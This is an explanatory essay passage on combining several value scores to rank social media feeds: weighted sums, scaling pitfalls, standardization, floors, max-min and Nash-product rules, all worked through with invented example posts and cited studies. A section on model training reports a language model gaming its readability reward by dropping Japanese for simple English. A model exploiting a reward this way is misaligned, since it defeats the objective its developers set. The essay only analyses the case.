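Measuring how often a classifier mistakes protest for hostility requires deliberately collecting enough protest posts. If protest makes up 2% of posts, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 protest posts. If the classifier wrongly flags 8 of them as hostile, the estimated false-positive rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be about 20% to 60%. With 200 protest posts and the same estimated rate, the range narrows to roughly 33% to 47%. The team should also report how often the classifier misses hostile posts from each group, because a classifier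 that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero.

Finally, people should read the posts that the hostility term pushes down furthest. To find them, the designer ranks the same feeds with and without the term and sorts the posts by how many places they lose. Reviewers from different political sides then judge those at the top of the list without seeing the scores. They need guidelines with questions about targets and threats, since people who judge only by civility may repeat the classifier's mistake. In the invented test above, a random 200 of the 995 flagged posts would include about 90 hostile posts, 94 ordinary ones and 16 protests. The team would probably learn more about what had gone wrong from reading those 16 than from the 5.7% figure. The reviewers should also read some posts that didn't fall, since these will include any calm contempt the classifier missed.

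## Adding the scores, and how one value comes to dominate

A platform that has scored its posts on several values can combine the scores as X combines its engagement predictions, in a weighted sum:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the post's score on the first value, w₁ is that value's weight, and so on for all n values. The weights set how many points on one value make up for a point lost on another. If civic voice has a weight of 1 and calm has a weight of 0.5, a post needs two more points of calm to make up for one point less of civic voice. How much a value affects the order of posts also depends on how the designer measured it, so calm does not necessarily matter half as much as civic voice. With some measurements, a value with a small weight can determine nearly the whole order.

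This example uses five invented posts. Interest is the engagement the platform predicts, and calm is a lack of anger and hostility. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is 1.

| Post | Interest | Calm | Civic voice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry call to march | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| News report | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Hiking photo | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Recipe | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
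| Partisan insult | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The call to march ranks first even though it loses most of the available points for calm. The insult is the most interesting of the five but ranks last.

### Nineteen values in people's own feeds

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues re-ranked people's X feeds by a weighted sum of each post's scores on the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. They gave GPT-4o the post's text, images and links, along with definitions of the values and two examples that the researchers had rated. The model scored each value from 0, if the post didn't support it, to 6, if the post strongly expressed it.

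Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked these ratings on about 4,500 posts that at least four people had rated. The model's ratings differed from the people's average by 0.95 points, while a typical person's differed from the average of the others by 1.07. For universal concern, the value closest to protest, the figures were 1.16 and 1.38. The model was therefore at least as good as one ordinary rater, but an error of one point can reorder posts with similar totals.

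Users set each weight between −1 and 1, and any value they left alone had a weight of 0. The software sorted the posts by the weighted sum, keeping X's order for ties. The sum had no engagement term, because X had already selected the posts for engagement.

The researchers judged the method by whether people could recognize the values in the resulting feed. In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values, then compared two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts in each of four trials. Both feeds drew on the same set of about 270 posts from the person's own account, but one used X's order and the other ranked the posts by a single value that the person held strongly. People picked the feed with more of that value in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

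Some values were much easier to recognize than others. People picked the right feed in 89% of the trials on universal concern, but in only 47% of those on interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others. The 47% comes from just 17 trials, so the true rate could be well above or below chance.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four or five sliders, or all 19. They then tried to tell their own feed from X's. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. Recognition didn't fall much further as the number of sliders rose.

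The researchers hadn't planned to compare one slider with several, so this drop is weaker evidence than the main result. It also nearly disappeared in a smaller follow-up with 69 people, who compared their feed with a random shuffle instead of X's order. There, people with one slider were right 71% of the time, compared with 69% for people with all 19.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to keep several values in mind at once. Recognition may also weaken because of how the scores add up. If the values are unrelated and have the same weight and spread, each one's correlation with the total is 1 divided by the square root of the number of values. That is 0.5 for four values and 0.23 for 19, so a person looking for any one value will see less of it as more are added.

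The comparison with X's own order used Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings of the same posts pair by pair. τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The five invented posts make ten pairs. Ranking them by interest alone gives the order insult, march, photo, recipe, report. This ranking and the equal-weights ranking agree on four pairs and disagree on six, so τ = (4 − 6) ÷ 10 = −0.2.

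The 188 feeds in the analysis came from the 47 people who could move every slider. The average τ across these feeds was 0.06, which means that the value ranking and X's ranking agreed on about 53% of pairs of posts, when two unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so some people's settings mostly reversed X's order, while other people's settings left most of it in place.

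### A score on a longer scale

The simplest way for one value to dominate by accident is for its scores to have a wider range than the others. The PolitiFeed total runs from 8 to 24. A designer who subtracts the total from 24, so that a higher number means a calmer post, gets a calm score from 0 to 16. If the designer adds this to the other two scores, which run from 0 to 1, and leaves every weight at 1, the calm score can dominate the ranking.

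| Post | Interest | Calm | Civic voice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking photo | 0.6 | 16 | 0 | 16.6 |
| Recipe | 0.5 | 16 | 0 | 16.5 |
| News report | 0.4 | 14.4 | 0.6 | 15.4 |
| Angry call to march | 0.7 | 4.8 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Partisan insult | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

This is the order by calm alone, with interest breaking the tie between the photo and the recipe. The τ between this order and the original is 0. The scale could have been much shorter, since any range above 5 points gives the same result.

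How much a prediction adds to a post's score depends on its scale as well as its weight, as X's published weights show. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, each predicted second that a user will spend on a post had a weight of 0.004 in August 2026, compared with 0.5 for the predicted chance of a like. But the predicted time can be dozens of seconds, while the chance of a like can't exceed 1. Thirty predicted seconds add 0.12 to a post's score, while a 20% chance of a like adds 0.10.

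On Facebook, some posts had engagement scores so large that they overwhelmed a penalty meant to protect other values. According to internal documents described by Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems flagged as bad. This pushed most such posts far down the feed, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top. One employee wrote of the worry that "civic demotions" were not working.

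The remedy is to put every score on the same scale before adding. The designer subtracts the lowest possible score and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest, which turns the range from 8 to 24 into one from 0 to 1. This works well for ratings with fixed ends but badly for a score with no upper limit, because the designer then has to use the highest score observed. If one post scores a billion and the rest score below a thousand, all the others end up in the bottom millionth of the scale.

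### The same quality counted twice

Suppose all the scores run from 0 to 1 again, and the designer adds politeness as a fourth value with a weight of 1. If the model gives each post the same rating for politeness as for calm, calm in effect counts double, though nobody decided that it should. The totals become 2.8 for the news report, 2.6 for the photo, 2.5 for the recipe, 2.3 for the march and 0.8 for the insult, so the march falls from first to fourth.

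Indexes that compare countries often have this problem. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* describes one with 166 equally weighted indicators, of which 57 concern the environment. The environment therefore makes up 34% of the index, simply because there are so many ways to measure it.

Schwartz's 19 values also fall into four regions of unequal size. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' version, conservation contains six values, self-transcendence five, and the other two regions four each. Someone who raised every slider by the same amount to make the regions count equally would give conservation six sliders' worth of weight and openness to change only four.

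A single post can also collect points from several related values. One example the researchers gave GPT-4o was a post by someone filming civilians whom snipers had shot at as they carried white flags. The researchers rated it 6 for caring, 5 for equality and 3 for tolerance. If a user gave each of these values a weight of 1, the post would gain 14 points, while a post that expressed only one of them, as strongly as possible, would gain 6. The overlap helps a report of an apparent injustice in this case, and three overlapping measures of civility, each with a positive weight, would give polite posts a similar advantage.

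When two scores are nearly identical, merging them or splitting one weight between them works, though merging can hide a difference that matters, as in the example of hostility and protest. Scores that overlap only partly are harder to weight. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights. All three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are unrelated to either. Variation in publications then accounts for about 23% of the variation in the total, while teaching and administration each account for about 66%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because teaching and administration overlap.

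The dean could give all three equal influence by cutting the weights of teaching and administration to about 0.59 each. This works because the example is simple. Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indexes, including two university league tables and two versions of the United Nations' Human Development Index, and found that, because of the correlations, often no set of positive weights could give the components their stated importance.

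### Scores that hardly differ

A value can also lose influence because posts barely differ on it. In the original table, the standard deviation of interest is 0.14, while those of calm and civic voice are both 0.41. All three have the same scale and weight, but interest varies about a third as much as the other two, so it has less effect on the order of posts.

Removing the values one at a time shows this. Removing interest puts the news report above the march and ties the photo with the recipe, but changes nothing else. Removing calm raises the insult from last to third. Removing civic voice drops the march from first to fourth.

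In another version of the dean's problem, the three scores are unrelated, but publications have seven times the variance (the standard deviation squared) of each of the others. With equal weights, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total. The paper lists 1.6% for each of the other two scores, but its formula gives 11%. Either way, a lecturer who wants a good rating has an incentive to neglect teaching and concentrate on publications.

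According to company documentation quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web tool, Twitter's engineers first set the weights so that each predicted action contributed about the same amount to the score on average. They later adjusted the weights to improve the platform's own measures of success. But equal average contributions don't guarantee equal influence on the ranking. If every post had the same predicted chance of a reply, the reply term would add the same amount to every score and never change the order.

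The usual remedy is to standardize each score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Every value then has a spread of 1. In the five-post example, the march stays first with 1.53 points, followed by the photo (0.10), the news report (−0.10), the recipe (−0.61) and the insult (−0.91). Interest now has enough influence to lift the photo above the news report.

Whether that is an improvement depends on why interest varied so little. Posts that have passed through an engagement filter may really be about equally interesting, and standardizing then magnifies differences that users would hardly notice. Standardizing each slate separately has the same effect. In a slate where every post scores between 0.98 and 1 for calm, a tiny rating error could move a post most of the way down the slate.

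Rare values cause the opposite problem. Suppose 2% of posts score 1 for civic voice and the rest score 0. The standard deviation is 0.14, so a protest post gets (1 − 0.02) ÷ 0.14, or 7 points, while a perfectly calm post in the five-post example gets less than 1. With equal weights, nearly every protest post would go to the top, regardless of its scores on other values. Paruolo and colleagues warn that standardizing may work poorly for such lopsided scores. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' data, most posts scored 0 on any given value.

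Standardized scores also change as the mix of posts changes. After a month of angry argument, the average post is less calm, so the same post gets a higher calm score than before. A platform that wants to compare months should calculate the averages and standard deviations from a fixed sample and update them only deliberately.

### Reporting each value's influence

Whichever scores it uses, a platform can publish each value's weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores (w × σ), which combines the scores' scale and spread with the weight. The table gives each value's share of the total w × σ for the five posts, counting the two copies of calm together.

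| Version | Interest | Calm | Civic voice | Place of the march |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 15% | 43% | 43% | First |
| Calm from 0 to 16 | 2% | 92% | 6% | Fourth |
| Calm entered twice | 10% | 60% | 30% | Fourth |
| Standardized scores | 33% | 33% | 33% | First |

Anyone who saw 92% in the second row would know at once that something had gone wrong, although the published weights were all 1.

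The figure treats the values as unrelated, but among the five posts, interest and calm have a correlation of −0.86 because the most interesting posts are the angriest. With equal weights, this makes the correlation between interest and the final score −0.57, so more interesting posts tend to rank lower even though the formula rewards interest. Standardizing the values doesn't give them equal influence either. Interest and calm then almost cancel each other out, with correlations of 0.09 and −0.09 with the final score. Civic voice has a correlation of 0.84, so the feed mostly follows that one value even though all three have equal weights and equal spreads.

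Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, offer tools for this problem. One estimates how much less the final score would vary if a given value were the same for everyone, and separates the part that comes from the value's correlations with other values. Another searches for weights that bring each value's influence as close as possible to what the designer intended. They also describe a sustainability index whose reviewers concluded that its opposed measures should be shown side by side rather than combined into one number. A feed can't do this, because it has to put one post above another.

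Platforms should therefore report each value's correlation with the final score alongside its weight times the standard deviation of its scores (w × σ), and rerun the ranking without each value in turn. The rerun is cruder, but it shows which posts move, which is what users would notice.

### One reward swamping another in model training

Developers of language models have run into the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a formula scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers who want several qualities often add up a score, or reward, for each. If one score dominates the sum, it can do more damage than in a feed, because training changes what the model writes, while a feed only reorders existing posts.

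Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more between answers, and it dominated training. One model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese and answered in simple English, which scored 0.99 for Japanese readability.

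The paper proves that, when rewards are unrelated, each reward's correlation with the training signal equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. The same reasoning explains why w × σ is a useful figure for a feed. Ichihara and colleagues then standardized each reward before adding them. A separate model, used as a judge, rated the resulting translations better than the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for translations from a model trained on the plain sum. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that standardizing also helped an image generator, raising a measure of how faithfully the image followed the request by 10.5% and a measure of how much people would like it by 3.5%.

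Standardizing can't correct for one reward being much easier to earn than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for solving mathematical problems and for keeping their answers short. The models quickly learned to be brief, but their accuracy fell at first. Cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often one model exceeded the length limit, and only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect. The researchers got more predictable results when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, which a plain weighted sum can't do.

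Something similar could happen on a platform if writers learn what the feed rewards, though this is an analogy with model training rather than a finding about feeds. A writer can earn points for calm by avoiding politics, while an informative post takes work. Calm posts might then spread faster than you would expect from the weight given to calm.

In other tests, standardizing greatly lowered accuracy. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, used Liu's method to train Alibaba's model Qwen3-8B on accuracy and length. The trained model kept within the length limit 99.99% of the time, but its average accuracy on five sets of mathematical problems was only 14.7%, compared with 33.3% before training and 46.3% after training with the plain sum. Jiang and colleagues argue that a reward that hardly varies may be mostly noise, and that standardizing gives this noise as much weight as a useful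 signal.

Liu and colleagues found their method better than the plain sum, but each team's method did best in its own tests, so the disagreement remains open. Jiang and colleagues' alternative multiplies each standardized reward back by its standard deviation. This changes the size of the training steps, which may make training steadier, but it ranks the answers to a question exactly as the plain sum does. A feed uses only the order, so it would be the same under either method.

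These experiments support trying standardization in feeds and then checking its effect. The designer should compare the order of posts before and after, particularly for values on which most posts have almost the same score.

### Balances that no weights can reach

Even with perfect measurement, adding the scores cannot select some balanced feeds. Suppose a platform has scored three possible feeds for calm and civic voice.

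| Feed | Calm | Civic voice | Total with weights w and 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only calm posts | 1 | 0 | w |
| Only protest | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Whatever w is, either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme feeds always beats the balanced one. Yet the balanced feed is on the Pareto frontier, because neither of the others is better on both values. Many people who care about calm and civic voice would prefer a moderate amount of each to a feed that lacks one of them entirely.

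The balanced feed never wins because of where it lies on a chart with calm on one axis and civic voice on the other. All the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and choosing the feed with the highest sum is like pushing this line outwards until it touches the last available feed. The balanced feed lies just inside the straight line between the two extremes, so the moving line always reaches one of the extremes last. If the balanced feed scored 0.55 on both values, it would lie outside the line between the extremes and would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

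*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, warns that weighted sums tend towards extreme solutions and are risky when nobody knows the shape of the frontier. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of software that designs physical structures, compares the weighted sum with two other methods and concludes that trying more weights doesn't help. It still recommends the weighted sum for a first exploration, which is a sensible use in feeds too.

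Platforms usually sort individual posts rather than whole feeds, so a small change in the weights can change the feed a lot. Suppose there are 100 candidates for 35 places. Fifty are calm posts that score 1 for calm and 0 for civic voice, and fifty are protest posts with the reverse scores. With a weight of 0.51 on calm and 0.49 on civic voice, all 35 places go to calm posts. If the platform swaps the weights, all 35 go to protest posts. At equal weights, every post ties, and the mixture depends on how the software breaks ties. Real scores vary more, so real feeds change more gradually, but the sum still has no term for how many protest posts the feed already contains.

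Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that linear weights also can't express a preference for particular combinations of values. A user might want posts that express both caring and social stability, but only when they concern politics. A sum credits each value separately, wherever it appears. A platform that wants some calm and some civic voice in every slate has to build that requirement into the ranking directly, for example by setting a minimum for each.

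## Minimums, limits and other rules that keep every value in play

Whatever weights it uses, a weighted sum can fail to select a balanced feed, and it doesn't account for how much protest the feed already contains. Designers can avoid both problems with rules that score the whole slate, meaning the set of posts shown together. Suppose a slate holds three of the five posts from the earlier example, and its score on each value is the sum of its posts' scores. Four of the ten possible slates are enough to show how these rules differ.

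| Slate | Interest | Calm | Civic voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo, recipe, report | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Photo, recipe, march | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Photo, report, march | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Report, march, insult | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

A platform that ranked by calm alone would show the first slate, which leaves out the call to march.

### Setting a floor

A floor is a minimum amount of one value that a slate must contain. The platform makes one value as high as possible and holds the others to their floors:

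maximize V₁(S) subject to V₂(S) ≥ m₂, …, Vₙ(S) ≥ mₙ

Here V₁(S) is the total of the first value in slate S, and m₂ is the floor for the second. With a floor of 1.0 on civic voice, the calmest slate allowed is the photo, the recipe and the march. The floor lowers calm from 2.9 to 2.3. It protects civic voice however the designer scaled or weighted calm, because the rule never adds the two values together. But exceeding the floor doesn't improve a slate's ranking. The slate with 1.6 points of civic voice ranks below the one with 1.0 because it has 0.1 less calm.

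Feeds with advertising have set minimums for revenue. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations*, a 2016 paper, describes a method that maximizes clicks while keeping revenue above a set level. A quota is a simple minimum on the number of posts, like the "Add News" feed's allowance of up to 15% for news.

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe how YouTube uses floors, which they call guardrails. The software searches for the smallest weights that satisfy every floor, and repeats the search at regular intervals, such as daily. If a measure already exceeds its floor, the software sets that measure's weight to zero. In one test, engineers used a model known to reduce a certain property of the recommended videos. The property fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with automatic weights, which is still more than the 0.8% drop that routine retraining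 typically causes.

YouTube's minimums apply to averages across many recommendations. An average can stay above its minimum while one user sees dozens of civic posts and another sees none, so a platform that wants some civic posts in everyone's feed needs a minimum for each set of posts it shows a user.

### The price of a floor

Software often enforces a floor by adding a term to the main score:

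score = calm + λ × civic voice

The number λ (lambda) is called a Lagrange multiplier. The software starts with λ at zero and raises it until the slate meets the floor. The final λ shows how much calm the platform gives up for one more point of civic voice.

In the example, the photo and the recipe score 1 whatever the value of λ. The march scores 0.3 + λ, so it ties with them when λ reaches 0.7. The report, at 0.9 + 0.6λ, is already ahead of both by then. Just above 0.7, the feed shows the report, the march and the photo, which is chosen over the recipe because it scores higher on interest. Compared with the calmest slate, this one has 0.7 less calm and 1.0 more civic voice, so the calm lost per unit of civic voice gained matches λ.

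No value of λ produces the slate of photo, recipe and march, for the same reason that no weights could produce the balanced feed in the earlier example. Software has to compare whole slates to find this one. It loses 0.6 of calm and gains only 0.4 of civic voice, or 1.5 points of calm lost per point of civic voice gained. A designer who saw both trade-offs would probably raise the floor to 1.6, since the extra 0.6 of civic voice lowers calm by only another 0.1. With thousands of candidate posts, the jumps are smaller, and the λ method usually lands close to the floor.

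Finding λ is easy when there is only one floor. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) proves for a related system that raising λ never lowers the protected value, so a simple search works. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (2024) first ranks without the floor and stops if the result already satisfies it. Otherwise it picks one λ that is too low and one that is too high, and keeps halving the gap between them. *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* (2022) predicts each user's λ from information about that user to save time. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) adjusts λ after filling each place, so that the protected value counts for more while the slate lacks it and less once the slate has nearly enough.

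Platforms should record how much of the other values they must give up to raise each value slightly. If that amount suddenly rises tenfold for civic voice, good protest posts may have become scarce, or the classifier may have stopped recognizing them.

### When a slate can't satisfy every floor

A floor of 2.0 on civic voice cannot be met in the example, because no three posts total more than 1.6. Two floors can also conflict even if each can be met alone. For example, only one slate reaches a floor of 2.5 on calm, and its civic voice total is 0.6, so it fails a floor of 1.0 on civic voice.

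The designer can decide in advance which minimum to relax if the feed can't meet both. If civic voice takes priority, the feed shows the calmest slate with at least 1.0 of civic voice, which is the photo, the recipe and the march. If calm takes priority, it shows the photo, the recipe and the report.

Alternatively, the designer can subtract a penalty for each point by which a slate falls short of either floor. Suppose the platform maximizes interest and the penalty is 1 per point. The photo, recipe and march win with 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. If the penalty for missing calm is five times as large, they score 0.8 and lose to the photo, recipe and report, which score 1.1. This method always produces an answer, but the penalties are themselves weights and need the same scrutiny.

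A third method sets the floor according to which posts are available. If the floor is half of the most civic voice that any slate could contain, it is 0.8 in the example and falls to zero when nobody has posted a protest. This avoids filling the feed with bad posts on a quiet day. But a platform whose earlier filters removed every protest would also meet the floor, so someone has to check the candidate pool as well as the final feed.

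### A floor for groups of readers

A minimum can protect groups of people instead of a value. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) wanted to rank comments by civility or bridging without hiding legitimate views. They used a rule from the theory of elections called justified representation. If a platform shows 8 comments, and at least an eighth of the users all approve of the same comment, then at least one user in that group must approve of a comment that is shown.

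The researchers, who work at Meta, tested the rule on comments about campus protests and the right to assemble. The comments came from two online sessions with about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions, the researchers chose eight comments twice, once with the rule and once without it. In the last column, 1 means the rule caused no loss.

| Comments ranked by | People who approved of none of the eight, without the rule | With the rule | Score without the rule ÷ score with it |
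|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Seven positive attributes from Perspective | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The rule lowered scores only slightly, and the last figure overstates its effect. The comments chosen with Perspective already satisfied the rule for all ten questions, so an exact method would have left them unchanged. The whole loss came from the researchers' use of a faster approximate method, which fills some places before it uses the scores.

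Revel and colleagues prove that the rule can lower the total score by any factor when a classifier scores comments by their text alone. The loss is limited if users fall into a few groups that each agree on some comment. With eight comments and three such groups, the best total score without the rule is at most 8 ÷ (8 − 3), or 1.6, times the best score with it.

The guarantee is weak. The people who approved of the discrimination complaint in the earlier example make up 12.5% of the town, enough to claim one of ten places. But if a quarter of them also like a dog photograph already on display, the other three quarters are only 9.4% of the town and lose their claim. The test also relied on a model's estimates of who would approve of what, and the researchers didn't try the rule on a live feed.

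### Raising the lowest value

Floors require somebody to choose a number for each value. The max-min rule avoids this by picking the slate whose lowest total is highest:

maximize the smallest of V₁(S), V₂(S), …, Vₙ(S)

In the example, two slates tie with a lowest total of 1.6. Both contain the report and the march, but one adds the photo and the other adds the recipe. A common version of the rule then compares the next-lowest totals and picks the slate with the photo, 1.7 to 1.6.

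Maximizing the lowest total protects whichever value is doing worst, but it may greatly reduce the other values for a tiny gain in that one. It would rank a slate with 0.7 on every value above one with 0.6 on civic voice and 2.5 on the other two. If the least reliable classifier tends to give low scores, those scores also determine the whole ranking. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024) considers a softer version that adds up several of the lowest totals instead of using only the lowest.

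### Multiplying the totals

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies the totals:

maximize V₁(S) × V₂(S) × … × Vₙ(S)

The slate with the photo, report and march has the highest product, 1.7 × 2.2 × 1.6, or about 6.0. The calmest slate gets only 2.6 because it has little civic voice, and halving any total halves the product.

The designer has to multiply the totals for slates, not the scores of single posts, because a good feed can contain posts that each do one thing well. Multiplying the scores of single posts would give the march 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.21 and the report 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.22, but the photo, recipe and insult would all score zero because they have no civic voice. The insult would then tie with the photo and the recipe for third place.

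*Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) gives an example of what maximizing a sum can leave out. Two readers can each be shown one of two stories. The first story's relevance is 0.8 to one reader and 0.5 to the other, and the second story's is 0.3 and 0.4. Showing both readers the first story gives the highest total relevance, 1.3, but nobody sees the second. Maximizing the product of the two stories' relevance totals gives each story one reader. The sum drops only to 1.2, and the second story gets 0.4 instead of nothing.

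Changing a value's scale doesn't affect which slate has the highest product, but shifting its zero point can. If calm ran from 0 to 16, every slate's product would be 16 times as large and the order would stay the same. But if raters scored civic voice from 3 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, the slate without the march would win by 41.8 to 39.6, because a post with no civic voice would still get 3 out of 4.

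Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, study the product as a way to decide when a person is unsure which moral theory is right. They raise each theory's gain to the power of its probability, and a designer can raise each value's score to the power of its weight in the same way. Listing a value twice then does no harm if the two entries split its weight, since calm^0.2 × calm^0.3 = calm^0.5.

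They tentatively conclude that the product is worse than a version of the weighted average, partly because it can rate a coin toss between two options as highly as a compromise between them. Suppose a platform shows only calm posts on Monday and only protest on Tuesday. If it multiplies the two-day totals for calm and protest, this scores as high as a mixed feed on both days. If it multiplies the totals within each slate, every slate scores zero. Multiplying slate by slate is therefore better for a platform that wants users to see a mixture each time they open the app.

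The product also fails when no candidate in the pool contributes to one of the values. *Diversity-Fair Online Selection* (2025) notes that the best possible product is then zero. Every slate ties at zero, so the software should leave that value out of the product until the feed next loads.

### Diminishing returns

A platform can also make each further helping of a value worth less than the one before, for instance by adding up square roots:

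maximize w₁√V₁(S) + w₂√V₂(S) + … + wₙ√Vₙ(S)

The first full point of civic voice then adds 1 to the root, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. This prevents the sudden jumps that occur with the plain sum. With weights of 0.51 on calm and 0.49 on protest, the plain sum gave all 35 places to calm posts. Square roots give 18 places to calm and 17 to protest, and swapping the weights moves only one place.

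Adding logarithms, which flatten even faster, gives the same choice as the Nash product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The places then divide roughly in proportion to the weights, so a weight of 0.75 on calm and 0.25 on protest gives calm 26 of the 35 places. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups the plain sum, the product and max-min in a single family of averages. A designer can move between them by changing one number, which controls how strongly the rule favours the lowest-scoring value.

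Diminishing returns don't guarantee every value a place in the feed, because a large enough weight on calm can still crowd out protest. With square roots, the choice of slate also depends on the scale used to measure each value.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, a platform ranks posts by the first value and uses the second only to break ties. If calm comes first, the feed shows the photo, recipe and report. Civic voice would matter only between posts with identical calm scores, and precise scores rarely tie, so calm almost always decides the ranking. Strict priority therefore suits requirements that a platform would never trade away, such as removing threats.

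A designer can loosen the rule by treating all slates within 0.7 of the highest calm score as tied on calm, then choosing the one with the most civic voice. This selects the photo, report and march, the same slate that a floor of 2.2 on calm would select.

The next table shows how each rule copes with the earlier scaling mistake.

| Rule | Slate when calm runs from 0 to 1 | Slate when calm runs from 0 to 16 |
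|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Photo, report, march | Photo, recipe, report |
| Most calm, with a floor of 1.0 on civic voice | Photo, recipe, march | Photo, recipe, march |
| Max-min | Photo, report, march | Report, march, insult |
| Nash product | Photo, report, march | Photo, report, march |
| Square roots | Photo, report, march | Photo, recipe, report |
| Calm first | Photo, recipe, report | Photo, recipe, report |

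When the values are scaled correctly, the plain sum does as well as the more elaborate rules. The scaling mistake makes the sum leave out the post about the march. It also makes max-min include the insulting post, because max-min depends only on the value with the lowest total. That value is never calm, so calm no longer affects the result.

Philosophers call a related problem fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define it as one moral theory dominating a decision even though the person has little confidence in it. One of their remedies is to use the median. Ranking the five posts by the middle of their three scores puts the march first on either scale. But a post's median stays the same however low its lowest score is, so a vicious post with no calm would beat the march if it scored 0.8 for interest and 1 for civic voice.

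### Exceptions

An exception switches a penalty off in certain cases. "Don't rank a post lower for anger unless it makes a threat" becomes:

penalty = weight × hostility × threat

Threat is 1 if the post threatens somebody and 0 if it doesn't. The hospital complaint contains no threat, so it keeps its full 0.18 and stays above the dog photograph.

This exception protects every angry post that qualifies, while a minimum protects only as many as are needed to meet it. But the exception doesn't ensure that anyone sees a qualifying post, since a hundred more engaging posts could still rank above it. A platform may therefore want both the exception and a minimum.

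As written, the rule spares a post that calls millions of people vermin without threatening them, so the condition should also cover contempt for a group. The whole penalty also returns if the classifier mistakes a complaint for a threat. The designer can reduce the effect of such errors by multiplying the penalty by the estimated probability of a threat. At a probability of 10%, the complaint loses 0.004 instead of 0.04 and stays ahead of the photograph. This works when the classifier is occasionally unsure, but one that mistakes most angry posts for threats would undo the exception.

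### Credibility without the platform's scores

All these rules require access to the platform's own scores, which a browser extension usually doesn't have. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, June 2026) describes a method that uses the platform's order instead. It raises credible posts while limiting how far the posts move. Movement is measured by adding up the number of places each post shifts, a total known as Spearman's footrule. Moving the insult from first to last in a feed of five shifts the other four posts up by one place each, so the total is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8.

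The method multiplies this distance by a weight, subtracts the credibility of the posts the user is likely to see, and minimizes the result. With a very large weight, the platform's order stays the same, and with a very small one, credibility alone determines the order. The distance term keeps credibility from unintentionally dominating the ranking, but it also favors the posts the platform put first. Moving a credible report up from 40th place adds a large penalty, even if the platform was wrong to put it there.

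The researchers define credibility as the chance that a random fact-checker would not call a post misleading. They estimate it using X's Community Notes (corrections that users add to posts), ratings of those notes, and a language model that looks up news articles. Because they couldn't reproduce X's real feed, they built 500 test feeds for each year from 2021 to 2024, each with 50 posts ranked by likes. They compared their method with the best trade-offs available to someone who knew the original scores.

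The method came within 7% of those trade-offs on both credibility and original score. For users who see about five posts per visit, the gap was less than 4%. It was wider for users who see about 20, because the footrule counts a shift near the bottom of the feed as heavily as one near the top. A browser extension can therefore do nearly as well as the platform could with the same weighted sum. The benchmark was a weighted sum, so the test doesn't show whether the method finds balanced feeds that weighted sums miss. The test also didn't measure whether readers believed fewer false claims.

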